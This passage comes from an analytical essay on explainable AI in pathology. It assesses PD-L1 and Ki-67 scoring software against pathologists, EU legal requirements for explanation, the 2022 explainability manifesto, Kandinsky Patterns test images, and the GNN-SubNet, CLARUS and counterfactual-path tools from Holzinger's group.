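
The abstract gives higher values for the programs at the 50% cutoff, 0.672 for Visiopharm and 0.354 for Roche, but the order is the same. A fairer human comparison at this cutoff compares each pathologist with the median of the other five, which gives values from 0.794 to 1. The programs were therefore clearly worse where the pathologists were most reliable. Below 50%, the pathologists often disagreed with each other, and Visiopharm's program came close to their level of agreement. The margins of error are wide because the study had only 51 cases from one hospital.

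Nobody in the study received an explanation from either program, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped, but one illustrated case suggests why a pathologist might want one. The pathologists arrived at 75%, Visiopharm at 60% and Roche at 45%. Plass and colleagues attribute the errors to the programs counting dead tumour cells and macrophages, a type of immune cell, as positive tumour cells. But extra positive cells would raise the percentage. If 75 of 100 tumour cells are positive and a program adds 20 positive cells by mistake, the score becomes 95/120, or 79%. Some other error must have lowered the scores, perhaps positive cells that the programs missed. A display of every counted cell would let a pathologist identify the error.

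### Does proof of validity need an explanation?

Holzinger's group also makes a legal argument for explanation. The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics (IVDR) covers tests on samples taken from the body and the software that analyses them. A manufacturer must prove that the software's output is linked to the patient's condition (scientific validity), that the software measures its target reliably (analytical performance), and that it works in the hands of medical experts (clinical performance). Plass and colleagues argue that a manufacturer cannot prove scientific validity for a black box, because proving it requires explaining why the software works in general.

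They distinguish two cases. For Ki-67, earlier studies have linked the labelling index to tumour growth, so the manufacturer only has to show that the program computes the index. It can do this by having the program mark each nucleus as positive or negative and calculate the percentage of positive nuclei from the marks. A pathologist can then check the count, even though the network that classifies each nucleus is still a black box. This is possible because the program divides its task into small steps with visible results, which requires none of the five forms of explanation.

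The other case is an algorithm that predicts survival in colorectal cancer. Its developers let it find its own features instead of training it on known ones. When experts examined the image regions that it associated with high risk, they noticed small groups of tumour cells close to fat cells and named the feature "tumour-associated fat". No earlier research had established that this feature matters. Plass and colleagues therefore call for independent studies to show that the feature correlates with survival in other groups of patients.

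This remedy weakens the argument. If a correlation in independent patients can validate tumour-associated fat, the same kind of study could validate the algorithm's own risk score, and nobody would need to know what the score is based on. The explanation was still valuable, because it turned an opaque score into a feature that other pathologists can look for, test and perhaps explain biologically. Such explanations are also the hardest to judge. *Decoding pathology* notes that users struggle to evaluate a saliency map when nobody has described what the relevant tissue should look like.

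### Validation instead of explanation

Some critics think careful testing can largely replace explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody fully understood, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. When causal knowledge is so incomplete, London argued, verifying that a system is accurate matters more than explaining it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues added in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, since a doctor looking at a heat map must still guess whether the network responded to something sensible.

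Expert opinion has moved somewhat towards the critics. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered ground truth, performance and generalizability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended. Innani, You and colleagues, who report this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), write that explainability is not always required but contributes strongly to trust, especially when a technology is new or the stakes are high.

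The results for the PD-L1 programs partly support the critics. Roche's program agreed poorly with the pathologists in Graz, but in another study that Plass, Olteanu and colleagues cite, 51.6% of patients with a high score from the program responded to immunotherapy, compared with 25.0% of those with a low score. Patients need a correct prediction of whether the drug will work. Agreement with pathologists is only a substitute for that, and an explanation cannot show that the prediction is correct.

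The group's best reply is that a trial measures average performance under its own conditions, while a pathologist has to decide about one slide from her own laboratory. Staining differs between laboratories, and networks can pick up hidden signals such as the scanner or the age of the slide. If the hospitals in a trial share such a signal, the network will look accurate until somebody uses it elsewhere. An explanation may expose the problem earlier.

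This is a strong case for giving explanations to developers and to laboratories that check new software. For pathologists at the microscope, the case depends on whether they can verify the explanation, as they can with marked nuclei. The evidence for heat maps is weaker. In one experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the last gain was not statistically significant. Validation should therefore come first, with explanations added where users can check them.

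### What EU law requires

Holzinger told scilog that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "contains something like a right to explainability", and gave the example of a refused loan. His wording was suitably cautious, because the regulation's binding articles give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, while the phrase about a right to an explanation appears only in the non-binding preamble. The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened his reading. In February 2025, it ruled in an Austrian case that a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check could demand an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result.

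The right fits pathology poorly. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, but a pathologist who examines the slide and signs the report normally makes the decision herself. The right also belongs to the patient, whereas Holzinger's project was meant to help the doctor.

The EU AI Act comes closer to the project's aims. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret their output, and to allow effective human oversight. Diagnostic software is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under the IVDR. These duties do not yet bind manufacturers of such software in late 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

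The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, which includes credit scoring and emergency triage. It does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a diagnostic product. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* describes the right too broadly, as one held by anyone in the EU who receives a decision based on AI. EU law therefore supports the demand that pathologists be able to interpret a result, but it does not require causal understanding or any of the five forms of explanation.

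### What the expert adds

The case for explaining results to pathologists assumes that pathologists can improve on those results. Plass, Kargl and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a human in the loop can "sometimes – not always" contribute experience and conceptual knowledge that the best algorithms lack. The liver biopsy seems to support this. A program given only the slide cannot determine whether the patient drinks, although one that also receives the patient's record often can.

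Innani and colleagues describe existing pathology systems that combine slides with laboratory values, molecular profiles, earlier reports and radiology findings, and that can draft reports and give reasons in ordinary language. In 2026 it is therefore unsafe to assume that AI lacks context. The pathologists in the PD-L1 study outperformed two programs by telling tumour cells from other cells, which takes recognition rather than wider medical knowledge. Adding a person does not guarantee a better result either, since some of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians became less accurate when the AI was wrong.

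In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2025), Holzinger, Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller concede that complete oversight may no longer be feasible in some contexts, because AI may outpace human comprehension. They still expect well-chosen human interventions to preserve safety and accountability. The project originally aimed to let medical professionals retrace a machine's decision whenever they wished, so this is a narrower role. That makes it more important to know which results a person can usefully check. A pathologist can check a Ki-67 count nucleus by nucleus, but she can't check a survival prediction that way if it rests on a feature nobody has described yet.

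## Frameworks, test images and software

A pathologist can check a program's Ki-67 count because the developers decided what to show her. With a reference model, developers would make such decisions once for many systems. Holzinger and his co-authors came closest to one in a 2022 manifesto and in a proposal for combining several kinds of medical data. They also produced software that explains predictions made from gene networks, and artificial images for testing explanations.

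### The manifesto of 2022

*A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) defines explainability as the overlap of four qualities. A system is interpretable if a user can sense the cause of a decision and predict the system's results, and understandable if she can find out how it works. It is usable if she can easily learn to operate it, and useful if it meets one of her needs. Holzinger was one of the seven authors, and the Austrian grant paid for part of his work.

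A system can have some of these qualities without the others. A neural network may accurately predict which surgical patients will be readmitted within 30 days, but it will not help prevent readmission if it relies on sex and postcode. Another network may predict a disease from genes that every cell needs to function, but it is not interpretable because an expert will struggle to say why those genes matter for this disease. Users within one hospital also have different needs. A doctor answering an intensive care alarm has to recognize which vital signs triggered it, while an analyst who later studies the system's records may need to know how the system works.

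Builders who share a reference model need one meaning for each term, but the definition of understandability used by Combi and colleagues conflicts with the grant's abstract. They call a neural network inherently understandable because engineers know the function that connects its inputs to its output, while the abstract treats a network as a black box even for people who know its mathematics. Their manifesto also uses "explainability" to mean both the overlap of the four qualities and, in a passage on heat maps, the highlighting of the parts of a model that mattered.

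The rest of the manifesto consists of six propositions and related advice. It recommends that developers base interfaces on theories of how users think, and study the clinical setting before they choose an algorithm. Questionnaires can measure usability, but only long-term observation can establish usefulness, since a system that is easy to use may give doctors no new information. It also recommends that explainable systems be certified and later monitored, as drugs are. According to one proposition, medicine does not always need explanations, but according to the conclusion it does, with the amount adjusted to the user. These claims are compatible if developers always need explanations and doctors only sometimes do.

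The manifesto's advice is sensible, but it concerns the qualities of a finished system, not its parts. Unlike the OSI model, the manifesto does not specify what one part must pass to the next, so two teams could follow it and still build incompatible parts. It is a position paper and comes with no software or tests by clinicians.

### Questioning several kinds of data

Holzinger (2021) proposes in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* that experts choose the features they would use themselves and that developers train decision trees on those features. The trees serve as what he calls a "reference model", a benchmark for the reliability of a black-box model trained on all the data. The term is narrower here than in the grant's title, where it means a shared plan for building systems.

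Holzinger recommends combining the data with existing methods such as similarity network fusion, which builds a network of similar patients for each type of data and merges the networks into one. An explanation interface would then let the expert ask why the cells are smaller and closer together, or what would happen if they were slightly bigger. The program would arrange the counterfactuals in a graph, with features as nodes and combinations of features as links. Holzinger calls these "counterfactual paths". Ideally they would match the expert's decision tree, and she could correct the graph where they did not.

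Holzinger rejects the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models instead of explaining black boxes, because medicine would lose the best-performing methods. But a black box can only outperform a tree in cases where the two disagree. Comparing them can show a doctor which cases deserve a second look, but not which model is right.

In a related 2021 paper, Holzinger, Bernd Malle, Anna Saranti and Bastian Pfeifer proposed connecting images, text and genomic data in one graph, using medical knowledge bases for the first links. A graph neural network, which works on items and the links between them, would learn from this graph. They favoured graphs partly because developers can write causal links into them directly, though the reliability of each link depends on the evidence for it.

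Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler*, give the mathematics that a causal link requires. In a structural causal model, each variable depends on its direct causes and on unobserved noise:

*X*ᵣ := *f*ᵣ(*X*ₚₐ₍ᵣ₎, *U*ᵣ),

where *X*ₚₐ₍ᵣ₎ stands for the direct causes and *U*ᵣ for the noise. If a doctor changes one variable, the model recalculates everything that depends on it. The authors acknowledge that researchers typically lack a causal model that covers all the relevant factors. These papers are proposals for research, and clinicians had no finished system to test.

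### Kandinsky Patterns

Diagnoses often lack a certain ground truth, so Holzinger and Heimo Müller designed images that have one. Müller and Holzinger (2019), in *Kandinsky Patterns*, define a Kandinsky Figure as a square image with one or more geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. The objects do not overlap, the border does not cut them off, and people can easily tell them apart. A statement *s*(*k*) has the value 1 if it is true of a figure *k* and 0 if it is false. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which the statement is true:

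*K* = {*k* : *s*(*k*) = 1}.

In the main example, every figure has four objects, which are circles, squares or triangles in red, blue or yellow. A figure belongs to the pattern if its objects form two pairs, each of a single shape, and the colours match in one pair and differ in the other. A learner who sees only some labelled figures has to guess this rule. One wrong guess is that two pairs of matching shapes are enough, whatever their colours. Another is that the figure must have two circles of the same colour and two triangles of different colours.

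| Figure | True rule | "Any two pairs" | "Circles and triangles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red circles, a blue triangle, a yellow triangle | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One red circle, three blue squares | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Two red circles, two blue triangles | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Two red circles, a blue square, a yellow square | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

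The figure with two blue triangles is a near miss, which shows that "any two pairs" is too general. The figure with squares shows that "circles and triangles" is too specific. For any guess *h* and true rule *gt*, the revealing figures are those on which the two disagree:

(*K*ₕ \ *K*gt) ∪ (*K*gt \ *K*ₕ).

Researchers have to look for such figures deliberately, because random ones rarely expose a wrong rule. Four objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, have 9⁴ = 6,561 possible combinations. The true rule accepts 828 of them, if four objects of one shape count as two pairs. "Any two pairs" accepts those and 873 more, so it classifies 86.7% of all combinations correctly. "Circles and triangles" accepts only 108 but classifies 89.0% correctly. A program that rejected every figure would be correct for 87.4%.

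Researchers know the rule, so they can check an explanation against it. For example, an explanation that includes the two pairs but omits their colours is incomplete.

However, the rule is a ground truth only for the figures, not for what the network has learned. If a network follows "any two pairs" instead of the true rule, a faithful explanation should reveal that mistake, and an explanation that matched the true rule would misdescribe the network. Müller and Holzinger blur this distinction when they write that a successful classification algorithm can itself be seen as an explanation. Researchers need to test the network on near misses to find out which rule it follows before they can judge whether an explanation describes that rule.

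The Human-Centered AI Lab has made the data public in *dat kandinsky patterns* and has also published the program that generates the figures. It set three challenges for other researchers, with the main aim of explaining successful classifications in words that people understand.

### People and machines

Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller (2019), in *KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning*, report preliminary results from an online study with 271 participants. Most of the participants' explanations referred to the shape, colour or size of single objects, or to the number of objects. Comparisons such as "more" or "bigger" were significantly less common, and location played almost no role. Holzinger and his colleagues planned to compare these explanations with those of machines next.

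*Toward human-level concept learning* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2023) surveys 19 sets of test images and videos. It contains no experiment with Kandinsky Patterns, despite the phrase "pattern benchmarking" in its subtitle. It does describe a comparison of people and learning systems on Bongard-LOGO, a set of puzzles from 2020 in which the solver decides which of two groups a new drawing belongs to. People did better than the best systems of the time.

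Other researchers have tested machines on Kandinsky Patterns. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) used a neuro-symbolic system, which detects the objects in a figure with a neural network and then applies logical rules to them. One of the six patterns required five objects on a line, including a pair with the same shape and colour. Another required three red, three blue and three yellow objects. The system classified nearly all the test figures correctly, while a standard image network did little better than chance on most patterns. But the system received the rules in advance, so it did not have to do the harder part of the original challenge, discovering the pattern.

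A system can also reach correct answers through wrong concepts. BEARS, a method for neuro-symbolic systems, addresses these "reasoning shortcuts". In the Kandinsky task in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), which has 4,000 training examples, two figures share a pattern and the system has to choose a third that continues it. A system that mistakes every circle for a triangle and every triangle for a circle will still recognize whether two objects have the same shape, so its answers will be right and its explanations wrong. BEARS combines several networks to give users a more realistic measure of confidence in each concept.

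Neither experiment shows how well machines would do today, because both predate the vision-language models of late 2026, which answer questions about images in ordinary language.

### From shapes to tissue

Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller explained in the magazine *ERCIM News* that the idea for the patterns came from watching pathologists at work. Pathologists interpret shapes, colours and similarities, and speak of "geometrical architectures". Some of the patterns resemble their tasks. In one challenge, small objects form large shapes, much as cells form a gland. A rule about number and colour resembles counting stained nuclei for a Ki-67 index.

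However, real tissue violates most of the conditions for a Kandinsky Figure. Nuclei overlap, the edge of the sample cuts through cells, and nobody has a statement *s*(*k*) that correctly decides every case of fatty liver disease. Participants in the online study also almost ignored location when explaining images, whereas the pathologist who examined the liver biopsy noted that the swollen cells lay near the centres of the lobules.

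An explanation method that fails on images as simple as Kandinsky Patterns is unlikely to be reliable on tissue, but success on the patterns is weak evidence that it will work on tissue. Researchers could test whether results carry over by ranking several explanation methods on the patterns and checking whether the ranking holds for slides on which pathologists have marked the relevant cells. In their survey, Holzinger and colleagues name transfer to medicine as a goal of the patterns, but neither the survey nor the magazine article reports such a test.

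The patterns also do not currently test whether a network discovers causal principles, as Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller (2021) state in *KANDINSKYPatterns*. They suggest that counterfactuals could address this. However, turning a blue triangle yellow moves a figure into or out of a pattern by definition, whereas a treatment that changes the course of a disease does so causally.

### The library and the grammar

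The library of explanatory patterns and the grammar promised in the FWF's final summary do not appear in the manifesto, Holzinger's proposal for multi-modal causability or the 2023 survey. The summary does not name a publication that contains them. Judging by their titles, other publications on the FWF's list offer a taxonomy of explanations for pathology and design guidelines for data scientists. A taxonomy could help to organize the library, but it would not provide rules for combining the entries.

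The manifesto describes a library of this kind, made by a different team. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues studied how doctors would use a decision-support system in child health, worked out what explanations the doctors needed, and turned the resulting designs into a library of reusable patterns.

Kandinsky Patterns have part of a grammar. In their 2021 paper, Holzinger and colleagues list concepts of increasing complexity, from shape and colour through number and position to groups that people perceive as a whole, such as a flower. People combine these concepts with AND, OR and NOT. But Holzinger and colleagues also compare their patterns with CURI, a rival dataset that has a probabilistic grammar, and write that constructing a suitable grammar for their own patterns "is a requirement", so they did not have one in 2021. Even a complete grammar for figures would only produce descriptions, such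 as "two red circles AND a blue triangle". Explaining a network would take another rule that connects the description to the network's result.

In *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022) trained a graph neural network to tell symmetric Kandinsky Figures from asymmetric ones and identified the parts of each figure that most influenced the result. They then turned those parts into readable rules using inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. They expected rules about objects at the same height for vertical symmetry, and rules about diagonals between objects at different heights for asymmetric figures.

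This is the closest match to the project's promise, with concepts such as "same height" as the patterns and logic as the grammar. Holzinger was a co-author, but the concepts concern symmetry. A medical library would need concepts such as "swollen cell" or "inflamed portal field".

### GNN-SubNet

The group's software applies graph neural networks to disease. Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger published GNN-SubNet in 2022 to find groups of connected genes that distinguish patients with a disease from other patients. It works in four steps:

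1. The program represents every patient by the same network of proteins, with links between proteins that interact. Each protein carries two of the patient's measurements: how active its gene is, and how heavily chemical marks called methyl groups cover the gene's DNA.
2. A graph neural network learns to classify the patients.
3. An explanation method searches for a weight between 0 and 1 for each protein. It multiplies the protein's measurements by this weight and tries to preserve the network's results while keeping the weights small.
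4. The program scores each link by the weights of the two proteins it joins, divides the network into closely connected groups, and ranks the groups by their average weight.

In simplified form, the third step looks for the weights *m* that maximize

Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *m* ⊙ *x*ᵢ) − λ Σⱼ *m*ⱼ,

where *x*ᵢ are the measurements of patient *i*, *y*ᵢ is the network's result for that patient, and ⊙ multiplies each protein's measurements by its weight. GNNExplainer, the method that the group adapted, normally explains one case at a time. GNN-SubNet looks for one set of weights that works across many patients, because the aim is to learn about the disease.

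The team first tested the program on artificial networks in which they had planted the informative nodes, so they had a ground truth, as with Kandinsky Patterns. The program recovered those nodes. The team then applied it to kidney cancer data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public tumour database, and obtained ranked groups of genes. The comparison patients had other cancers, so a highly ranked group of genes may reflect differences between kidneys and other organs as well as between diseases. Biologists can treat the groups as candidates for further study. The code is public. The evaluation was computational and did not involve clinicians.

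### CLARUS

CLARUS, which Metsch and colleagues published in 2024, adds an explanation interface to such a network. A user selects a patient and sees the genes and links, scored by their relevance to the prediction. The user can then add or remove nodes and links and request a new prediction. If removing a high-scoring gene leaves the prediction unchanged, the network does not depend on that gene alone. The user can also retrain the network on the altered data, which makes CLARUS an example of a human-in-the-loop system.

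Her "what if" questions are about the model's output, not the disease, as with HDL cholesterol in the Framingham tool. When she removes a gene in CLARUS, the measurements for the remaining genes don't change, whereas switching off a gene in a patient can change the activity of many other genes.

Retraining carries a different risk, because an expert may delete a link that she wrongly considers biologically implausible. The retrained network will match her views more closely, but only testing it on data from new patients can show whether it has become more accurate.

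Metsch and colleagues describe CLARUS as a prototype. They made it available as a website and published the code, but did not report a trial with clinicians. It is therefore unknown whether CLARUS gives doctors the causal understanding its developers wanted to promote.

### Counterfactual paths

Pfeifer and colleagues published a working method for counterfactual paths in *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2025), four years after Holzinger sketched the idea. The method shuffles the values of one feature after another and records which sequences of features change the model's predictions. Features that often occur in these sequences count as important. A graph of medical knowledge can restrict the sequences to related features, such as interacting genes.

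Sequences can reveal effects that a test of single features would miss. For example, a model may predict a high risk if either of two laboratory values is raised. If both are raised, changing one does not lower the prediction, but changing both does. The method works with any black-box model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. It was tested on artificial and medical data, and the code is public, but the tests did not cover whether clinicians understand the paths.
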